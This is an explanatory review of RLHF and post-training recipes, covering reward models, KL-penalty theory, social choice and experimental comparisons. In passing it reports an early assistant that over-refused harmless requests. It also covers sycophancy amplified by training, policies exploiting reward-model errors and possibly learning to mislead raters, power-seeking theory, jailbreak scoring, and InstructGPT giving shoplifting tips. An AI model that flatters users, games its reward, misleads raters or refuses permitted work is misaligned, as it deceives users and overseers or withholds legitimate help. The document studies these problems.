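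Lambert and Timbers list DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that adopted the method, each with more than ten teachers, and *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) adds the latest GPT models. Some developers used other methods. Zhipu trained GLM-5 as a single model on reasoning, agentic and general tasks in turn, and Microsoft merged three specialists into MAI-Thinking-1 by SFT on the specialists' written reasoning.

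### Where human preferences still enter

Under this arrangement, RLHF often trains just one of many teachers, and some developers leave it out. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi scored helpfulness and safety with a language model that compared each answer with a detailed rubric (a list of criteria) and a reference answer. *Micius-Flash* (2026), on a model for semiconductor engineers, describes only two stages after pretraining: SFT, which also produces the four teachers, and distillation. The training has no separate preference stage, although the SFT data may reflect preferences from elsewhere.

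*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models, which output a single number, because they need extensive human labelling. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek uses the policy itself as a generative reward model, which reasons in text before giving its verdict. It trains the model to judge and to answer at the same time, using rubrics and a "minimal set" of human annotations, though its description of the method doesn't give the size of that set. This reduces the need for human labelling, but the judge is likely to share the policy's blind spots.

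Nvidia gives the clearest account of its human data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the older order of SFT, reinforcement learning in many environments, then RLHF. Nemotron 3 Super also ends with a separate RLHF stage, but Nvidia used its preference-trained judge throughout the earlier reinforcement learning as well. It built that judge from an open Alibaba model and trained it on three sources of human preferences: HelpSteer3, Nvidia's own published dataset; the commercially usable parts of a set of 140,000 LMArena conversations; and some newer comparisons that Nvidia had collected. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote on anonymous models' answers, so some of the judgements behind Nemotron 3 Super came from people Nvidia had neither hired nor trained.

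Nvidia also gives the judge principles written for the task, which lets the company steer the model on matters such as safety without collecting new labels. Nvidia's preferences therefore influence the judge through both the comparisons used to train it and these principles.

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia moved most of this into a chat teacher, which went through several cycles of RLHF. After each cycle, the team looked for weaknesses and chose new data to correct them. It found that larger policies were better at exploiting faults in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller, so it built a judge from Ultra itself. This helped, but Nvidia does not claim to have solved the problem. The team also added RLHF data when training another teacher, which covered instruction following and factual accuracy, to keep it from overfitting to its training tasks.

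Before any of this, Nvidia had used preferences to choose Ultra's SFT examples of conversation. It sampled several answers from another company's model and used one of its own generative reward models to select the best. If Nvidia trained that reward model on people's comparisons, as it did for Super, the "SFT model" had already learned from human preferences. Anyone who used it as a baseline without RLHF would underestimate the effect of those preferences.

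*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) shows how much weight the preference teacher can have. Nvidia trained Super's alignment teacher mainly by RLHF, with newly collected preference data, but doesn't specify whether people or models labelled the data. The judge compared each answer with a fixed answer from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B and averaged its scores over a rubric. This teacher received 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second, which was meant to improve chat and vision. From the batch sizes and numbers of steps, that comes to about 15,000 of some 56,000 prompts, so human feedback, or a substitute for it, was a substantial part of the last major stage.

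Nvidia also limited how quickly that second stage could change the student. It replaced the teacher with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% current student. In the earlier example, a token with probability 0.02 under the teacher and 0.10 under the student would have an advantage of −0.17 instead of −1.61. No token's advantage can fall below −0.22, so the student only gradually loses habits that the teacher lacks.

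### Rufus-Air: RLHF without new human feedback

The most complete open account of a 2026 recipe comes from Amazon. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, started from the public base model GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages, one after another:

SFT → reasoning → coding → instruction following → general tool use → coding agent → search agent → RLHF

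The SFT stage used about 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, many of which contained answers written by other companies' models. Amazon commissioned no new human labels for any stage.

The team placed RLHF last to limit how long the policy would train against a learned reward, because that kind of reward is the easiest to exploit. The team acknowledges, however, that each later stage changes the same parameters and can undo earlier gains.

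For the final stage, the team took only the prompts, 75,815 of them, from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences that Anthropic published in 2022. It did not use the human choices during training. Instead, the policy generated new answers, an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored them, and GRPO updated the policy. This stage added no new human judgements but relied indirectly on earlier ones, because Skywork's developers had built their preference data with a mixture of human and AI work. The term "RLHF" describes the method accurately but could mislead readers about who supplied the feedback.

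The team tried other data first and reported three failures:

- Training on all the HH-RLHF prompts, including those with missing or otherwise defective answers, noticeably damaged other abilities, above all coding and instruction following. The 75,815 prompts are what remained of 112,052 after filtering.
- HelpSteer3 offered more varied and complex tasks, but the reward model could not score them consistently. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
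- Prompts with detailed instructions or tool use were unsuitable altogether, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer had met all the conditions.

In each case the difficulty came from the limits of what the reward model could assess, not from how good the prompts looked to a person. HelpSteer3 had the widest average score gap between the answers people chose and those they rejected, but that gap came from answers already in the dataset and didn't guarantee good scores for the new answers the policy wrote in training.

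The run that Amazon kept also penalized overlong answers, because the team had noticed that answers grew longer during SFT and the earlier reinforcement learning without becoming correspondingly more useful. The penalty lowered an overlong answer's score only when its raw reward was positive.

The stage worked as intended. On the two parts of Arena-Hard v2, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing, while the other benchmarks monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points. Chang and colleagues measured the model just before and just after the stage, which gives better evidence of a single stage's effect than most developers provide. But the judge in Arena-Hard was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the gain shows that a model preferred the new answers, and people might not. The official version of GLM-4.5-Air still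 did better at creative writing, with 60.3%. The team also cautions that its order of stages worked but has not been shown to be the best, and that it never tried the multi-teacher alternative.

### More reinforcement learning, but mostly not from people

Reinforcement learning has grown from a small addition to pretraining into the larger part of the work for some models. Lambert compares the two in GPU-hours, meaning one AI chip running for one hour:

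| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | More than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times (estimate) |

Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Beam is the first open model from the American company Reflection AI and has 501 billion parameters. Thinking Machines, which developed Inkling 2 Small, disclosed how long pretraining took but not how many chips it used, so Lambert estimated the number of chips. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because chips work less efficiently while a model is generating answers.

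Only outside estimates are available for the largest companies. Lambert reproduces a chart in which the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

Human feedback accounts for very little of this growth. Lambert describes current reinforcement learning at the frontier as agentic training across about a million environments, where a model uses tools to complete long tasks and usually gets its reward from a test or a judge model. Such tasks need many attempts, more than 100 million in Beam's case. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere, since Rufus-Air's most expensive stage, among those the team could account for, was SFT.

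Computing time is a poor measure of how much people's preferences shape a model. A rater's choice uses almost no computation, and a reward model trained on a modest number of choices can score millions of answers. RLHF's share of the GPU-hours could therefore shrink to almost nothing while RLHF still determined the tone of the model's replies.

### What preference data costs, and who gets to see it

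Lambert estimates that using human comparisons well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. He gives the example of a smaller contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. Developers expect to throw out more of the early batches, while the vendor and buyer are still settling the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model. In Interconnects, he estimated, partly from rumour, that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1.

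This expense helps explain recipes like Amazon's. Lambert observes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI labels or a ready-made reward model. One set of old comparisons, including any errors in it, can then influence many later models.

Developers also guard these data more closely than most other parts of the process. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect them. Nvidia's HelpSteer series, the largest recent release, comes closest, but Nemotron 3 Super was also trained on newer comparisons that aren't in the series. An outsider who finds an odd behaviour in a finished model therefore usually can't check whether raters rewarded it, what their instructions were, or whether someone tampered with the labels. Developers who want to publish their data may not be free to, because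 vendors' standard contracts often forbid it.

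## What theory predicts about behaviour

Without seeing a developer's preference data, researchers can still work out what training on given preferences would do if everything went perfectly. They start from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

### Reweighting the answers a model could already give

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero, however high its score. Ideal training therefore selects among answers that the reference model could already write. Answers with equal scores keep their old proportions, so if the reference model used one wording three times as often as another with the same score, the ideal policy does too.

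Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as updating a belief. The reference model is the initial belief, the scores are the evidence, and β sets how much the evidence counts. Without the penalty, the policy would narrow even if the reward model were perfect. Asked for a poem, the best unpenalised policy would write the same top-scoring one every time. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between choosing the wrong target, because the reward does not capture what people want, and failing to reach the right one.

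The reference model could already write almost any answer, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability. A small β can make that probability large. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a score advantage of 0.5 multiplies an answer's odds by about 72 billion. In theory, an answer that the reference model would give once in a billion attempts would become the usual one if everything else scored 0.5 lower. PPO would almost certainly never find that answer, because it can only reinforce answers that the policy writes during training, and InstructGPT's policy wrote about eight per prompt.

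Real training also departs from the ideal for reasons other than limited sampling. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update on one prompt can change the answers to others. The network's architecture may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. Developers can also stop training before it reaches the ideal, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance. Resetting the reference model, by contrast, lets the policy move further from the original model. If a second round of training uses the first round's ideal policy as its reference, with the same reward, two rounds at β = 0.5 have the same ideal policy as one round at β = 0.25.

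### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula to work out when training increases sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) be the answer's weight. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty strength.) Then:

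change in how often the behaviour occurs = Cov(g, w) / average w

The covariance and the average are both over the reference model's answers. Under the ideal policy, the behaviour's frequency is the average of g × w divided by the average of w, and subtracting its old frequency leaves the covariance term. Because the average weight is always positive, a behaviour becomes more frequent exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward.

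This holds for any behaviour, including those raters never thought about. If long answers score well because they tend to be more complete, length will grow along with completeness. The theorem assumes that training reaches the ideal policy. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n without this assumption, because picking the top-scoring answer follows the rule exactly.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and every answer that agrees with it scores 0.5 more than every answer that corrects it. With β = 0.5, the weight of an agreeing answer is e^(0.5/0.5) times that of a correcting one, or about 2.72 times. If the reference model agreed 30% of the time, the ideal policy agrees in 0.30 × 2.72 / (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70) of its answers, or about 54%. If the reference model agreed 1% of the time, the ideal policy agrees about 2.7% of the time.

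The change in frequency depends on the old frequency, p, because it contains the factor p(1 − p). Shapira and colleagues conclude that training would barely increase agreement in a reference model that is confident of the facts, but this depends on β. With the same score gap, a β of about 0.11 would raise agreement from 1% to roughly 50%, and at 0.02 the policy would almost always agree.

The strength of training can even reverse the direction of the change. When β is large, the direction depends on the average scores of the two groups, but when β is small, a few exceptional answers can outweigh the rest. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 5% of correcting answers score 3 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.15. Starting from 30% agreement, light training with β = 5 raises agreement to 33%, but heavier training with β = 0.5 lowers it to 13%, because the corrections that score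 3 now dominate.

### How raters' bias becomes a reward for agreeing

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. The 0.5 gap in the example would arise if 62% of raters preferred the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if raters follow this model, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer.

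Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average, because averaging log-odds gives heavy losses more weight than narrow wins. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 65% of the time, and the remaining fifth are so absurd that they lose 98% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 52% of all comparisons, but their average score is 0.28 lower than the correction's. Raters' preferences and the scores can also diverge if no single set of scores fits the choices. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which raters favoured agreement by 0.32 in log-odds, but the best-fitting scores were slightly lower for agreement.

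This bias favours whatever the user believes, so it can reward opposite opinions from different users. A rater might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this. Finding out whether real raters favour agreement requires studying them.

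They did test how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from a public sycophancy test in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, which had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score, and the larger reward models did no better.

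These reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, but exceptions were common. The figure does not isolate the effect of agreement, because the team produced the two sets of answers with different instructions and did not control for length or tone. An encouraging style may therefore have affected the scores. Commercial reward models are often much larger and may behave differently.

The team then sampled answers from a separate SFT model and applied best-of-n selection. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell where it had favoured correction. This partly follows from the setup, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The new finding is that the gap measured on one model's instructed answers also predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers. A version of that SFT model trained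 with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is β × log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the worked example the penalty is 0.5, exactly the score gap, and agreement stays at 30%. Among all policies that don't increase agreement, the penalised one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty does not reduce sycophancy already in the reference model. It also requires a program that can detect during training when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and the policy could learn to exploit that program's errors. Shapira and colleagues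 did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

### What one score leaves out

Disagreement among raters causes a different problem from shared bias, even if every rater is honest and careful. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges and learns from its users' choices. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families.

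Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant gains users 1.2 units on average. But the answer that omits it wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher. If the reference model mentioned the grant half the time, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 mentions it about 6% of the time.

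Comparisons cannot reveal this mistake because they don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If the poorer students gained 2 units instead of 10, mentioning the grant would lower the average value, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The proof assumes that each person always picks the answer worth more to them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for noisy raters.

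Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the raters but is missing from the reward model's input. In this example, it is the user's income. If users mentioned their income in the prompt, the reward model could learn a different score for each group, so the limit applies only to information missing from the input, not to every difference between people.

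They also prove that, with hidden context, reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a score taken from an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen alternative. At the lowest possible loss, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that wins more often gets the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

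This often does no harm. If people's opinions scatter around each answer's average value at random and in the same way for every answer, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value. The Pell Grant example breaks that condition because a few people gain a lot and many lose a little. It is also not obvious that strong preferences should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

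Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on all the data scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. The harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

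Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range indicates that raters, or standards, may conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13% for the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the average instead gave 32%, worse than the ordinary reward model, so the benefit came from using the bottom of the range. The team tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them.

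### Reward learning as an election

With more than two answers, the method of combining preferences can decide the winner. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
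| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count ranks C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which starts from the head-to-head results and discards the narrowest when they conflict, elects B. The winners differ because the majority preferences form a cycle, with 12 voters preferring A to B, 13 preferring B to C and 15 preferring C to A. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but no single set of scores for the three options can represent the group's cycle.

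If these voters were raters who compared every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model would rank the options by Borda count and score C highest. It would predict that 51% of raters prefer C to B, although only 43% do.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such trouble is unavoidable. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all five of these conditions: it works however people rank the options, it produces a consistent group ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, no single voter dictates the result, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual way out is to give up the last condition. Reward learning gives it up too, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers were in the data.

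In the example, adding one near-copy of C changes the winner. If voters are evenly split between the two copies, B wins 54% of its comparisons and C wins 53%, because B now has an extra opponent that it usually beats. This matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but a developer must first decide when two answers count as close.

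A reward model can also fail to respect unanimous preferences. It respects them when it can score each answer independently, but a real reward model must score all answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model that can only add up fixed features of the text may rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

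Elections also give people reasons to vote dishonestly. If two of the nine voters who rank B first pretended that C was their last choice, B would win under the Borda count. They would need to know roughly how the others would vote. A paid rater may not care about the result, but a user or an interest group might. Some rules are harder to manipulate. Conitzer and colleagues point out that when people rate a single answer on a numerical scale, an exaggerated rating shifts the average but often leaves the median unchanged.

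Several proposals would make the choice of voting rule explicit. Conitzer and colleagues suggest either having a panel rank each set of answers and combining the rankings by a stated rule, or training a model to predict individual raters' scores and combining the predictions for a representative sample of the public. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can reveal the mix of opinions in the population, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

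Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find the policy whose answers people prefer most often over those of its strongest opponent, without using a score. For the 23 voters, without a KL penalty, that policy would give A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%, so C, the Borda winner, would appear least. Halpern and colleagues report that, in the worst case and with sharply decided raters, this method loses the least average value of any method given one comparison per rater. Real preferences may be far from the worst case.

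### Which problems belong to RLHF itself

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted the known problems into two groups. A "tractable" problem is one that developers could address by doing RLHF better. A "fundamental" one would require a method that is no longer RLHF, or separate safety measures to compensate. They call the distinction soft. Some of their verdicts were:

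| Problem | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raters are biased or unrepresentative | Tractable | Better selection and training of raters |
| A rater poisons the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
| Training reduces the variety of answers | Tractable | Methods that aim for a spread of answers |
| Raters cannot judge very difficult work | Fundamental | Human ability is limited |
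| The policy learns to mislead raters | Fundamental | People will always be fallible |
| One reward cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | A limit of AI alignment in general |
| The policy exploits errors in the reward | Fundamental | No learned reward is perfect |

Whether RLHF can represent a diverse society depends heavily on how RLHF is defined. Casper and colleagues define it strictly, as requiring a reward model. Nash learning drops the reward score but still trains on human comparisons, so it is a departure from RLHF under their definition and an improvement to RLHF under a looser one. Under either definition, someone still has to decide what a model should do when 13 people want B and 10 want C.

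The limits on human judgement are harder to remove by redefining the problem. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Conitzer and colleagues argue that a more diverse group of raters would give more accurate feedback on factual questions, but that works only if people make different mistakes, because every voting rule will reward an error that they all miss.

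Sycophancy appears to be only partly tractable. Shapira and colleagues' penalty could stop training from making it worse without any change in the raters. But the penalty applies only where the developer knows that the user is wrong, so it can't help with questions that nobody involved can check.

Another of the "fundamental" problems is that optimal reinforcement learning agents tend to seek power, because power helps with most goals. The theorems behind this claim are about agents that purely maximise reward. They don't apply directly to the ideal RLHF policy, which is a reweighted version of a model trained on human text, although that policy gets closer to pure reward maximisation as β shrinks.

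The conclusion about poisoning depends on the developer choosing the raters and being able to check their work. That condition fits InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, but not anonymous visitors voting on a public website or a dataset that a developer downloads years after someone else collected it. Casper and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how feasible such attacks were.

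## Experiments comparing models with and without RLHF

The formulas describe training that goes perfectly. To see what RLHF does in practice, researchers train two models from the same starting point, put only one through the preference stage, and compare the results. In most published comparisons, something else also differs, such as model size, the SFT examples or the judge.

### Better summaries, even of unfamiliar text

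In their 2020 summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues came close to a clean comparison by starting each RLHF model as a copy of an SFT model and then comparing the two. Raters gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries from the RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 20% of those from the SFT model of the same size and 23% of those written by humans. The gain was largest for coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary kept. Summary length explained about a third of the gap between the two models.

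The team then tested the models on news articles, although it had trained them to summarise only Reddit posts. The RLHF model did much better than the SFT model, and almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, while writing about half as much. So the RLHF model seems to have learned something about summarising in general from the comparisons. The standard was low, though, because raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary that the news-trained model had learned to copy.

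### InstructGPT, stage by stage

In 2022, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They also preferred it in 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size trained only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations, so training on human preferences improved the outputs well beyond what SFT had achieved.

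Ouyang and colleagues also ran automatic tests on the model at each stage. These are some of their results for the 175-billion-parameter models. Only the TruthfulQA prompts included worked examples (six sample questions with answers). InstructGPT is the PPO-ptx version, which had pretraining text mixed in.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
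| Toxicity when asked to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Toxicity when asked to be offensive | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 78% | 75% | 74% | 81% |

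TruthfulQA asks questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Almost all of the gain in truthfulness on these questions came with reinforcement learning. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, however, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. On customers' tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

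For toxicity, by contrast, SFT alone produced nearly all of the reduction when the prompt asked for respectful output. Without that instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, while the SFT model's was not. The preference stage seems to have made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

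The lower rows show what researchers call an alignment tax, a loss of skill caused by training a model to behave well. Plain PPO badly damaged translation and reading comprehension. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of that loss, but hardly any of the loss on DROP, most of which was already present in the SFT model. With a few worked examples in the prompt, however, InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP, compared with 35.3 for GPT-3. Training may therefore have weakened the model's tendency to answer in the expected form more than its ability to find the answer. Even raising β to 100 times its normal value on the smallest model did not reverse the losses.

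### What a preference win can show

The best-known InstructGPT result is that raters preferred the version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model was far less capable by other measures, scoring 55% on HellaSwag against GPT-3's 78%, and 26 on translation against 39. Raters chose the model that did what the prompt asked over the one with more knowledge. That is a sensible choice for a customer, but it does not rank the models by ability.

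Ouyang and colleagues checked two ways InstructGPT's wins over GPT-3 might have been an artefact. Raters who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have favoured that model. Neither check would catch an error that all raters overlook, because neither the reward nor the evaluation would penalise it.

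A win rate also doesn't measure how much better a model is. A model could win 85% of comparisons by being slightly better almost every time, or by being far better most of the time and much worse in the rest. The win rate also depends on what the judges were asked. InstructGPT gave fluent shoplifting tips to a user who asked for them, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to prioritising helpfulness in the training data.

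### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic studied that conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), using models of up to 52 billion parameters. They started from models already trained to behave as if a fixed prompt about being a good assistant were always present, and did not use an SFT stage on written answers. Raters asked for help and picked the better reply in one task, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

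Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other set, so the two standards often conflicted. A policy trained only for helpfulness was far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Raters found a model trained on both sets very helpful and much less harmful.

An earlier version had refused too much. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was easy to learn and earned nearly the highest possible harmlessness score, while helpfulness still had room to improve. The instructions to raters made this worse by having them always pick the more harmful reply. The model could learn from the data what to avoid, but the data contained no examples of an excellent reply, such as one that explains the danger and tries to talk the person out of it. The team partly corrected the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned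 to have raters choose the best reply in future.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected larger reward models less. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

Developers say they repeat rounds of RLHF because fresh comparisons help, and Bai and colleagues also tested this. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' replies and another on an equally large set, two-thirds of which came from later and better models. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data and the settings were the same, so the improvement came from the newer replies.

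### Skills lost and gained

Anthropic's results on skills contradict InstructGPT's. RLHF made the small models worse at standard tests, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on average when the prompt had no worked examples, and scored about the same as before when it included some. The larger models also got better at programming, although the human feedback included hardly any code.

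Model size can't be the whole explanation, because HellaSwag scores rose in Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model but fell under plain PPO in OpenAI's, which was more than three times as large. The two companies also used different prompts, different starting models and reward models of different sizes, and nobody has separated the effects of these factors. Bai and colleagues add that their raters had talked mostly to 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited those models best.

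A more recent comparison comes from Amazon's Rufus-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model whose training ended with an RLHF stage. During that stage, its score on one instruction-following test rose from 80.0 to 80.7, and its creative-writing score rose by 14 points. Its score fell from 85.0 to 83.75 on a mathematics test and from 54.0 to 51.4 on Seal-0, a web-search test. Chang and colleagues report two scores for the finished model on the same mathematics competition, 90.0 and 88.3, so changes of about that size may be mostly noise, but the creative-writing gain is too large to explain that way.

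Before the RLHF stage, reinforcement learning on coding problems had raised the coding score by 7.3 points, and a stage on instruction following had raised the score for that skill by 14.0. In this one recipe, the checkable rewards did most to improve skills, while the reward model improved open-ended writing and did little damage to other skills. However, the same team's failed run on unfiltered prompts harmed coding and instruction following, so whether RLHF harms a model's skills depends heavily on the data.

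### Unfamiliar requests

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested whether RLHF also helps when users ask for something unlike the training data. It compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Best-of-16 leaves the SFT model's parameters unchanged, so including it helped to separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. GPT-4 was used in place of human judges to compare each answer with a reference.

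Best-of-16 and PPO, the two methods that used a reward model, beat SFT throughout. Best-of-16 did best on summaries, followed by PPO, while PPO did best on general instructions. The summarisation ranking also held for the largest model tested from another family, OPT, with a reward model as the judge. Together with the OpenAI studies, these results make the advantage over SFT one of the better-replicated findings about RLHF.

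The evidence that RLHF *generalises* better is weaker. When the models went from Reddit posts to news, performance fell by about the same amount for all three methods, so PPO stayed ahead only because it had started ahead. The same was true on a moderately different set of instructions. PPO's performance fell much less than SFT's only on the hardest set, where each request contained several steps that built on one another. That result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one set of requests.

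The SFT examples, which Kirk and colleagues kept fixed, may also have been the weak point. Several later experiments suggest that keeping them fixed matters, but these experiments use task rewards instead of human preferences, so they test only the reinforcement learning part of RLHF.

- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on one task by six recipes and tested it on a broader suite. The three recipes that included SFT left the model worse than before training, even when reinforcement learning followed. The three that used only reinforcement learning left it better.
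- *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) blames such failures on training with the same fixed prompt wording. With varied prompts and worked reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on its decision-making tasks.
- *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes* (2026) proves a version of the same point for a simplified model with K possible answers to each type of problem. SFT generalises if every answer needed on new problems made up at least 1/log K of the training examples. At most log K answers can be that common, so SFT needs examples of the right methods in quantity, while reinforcement learning can find some for itself.

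A developer with narrow examples therefore has more to gain from reinforcement learning than one with varied examples.

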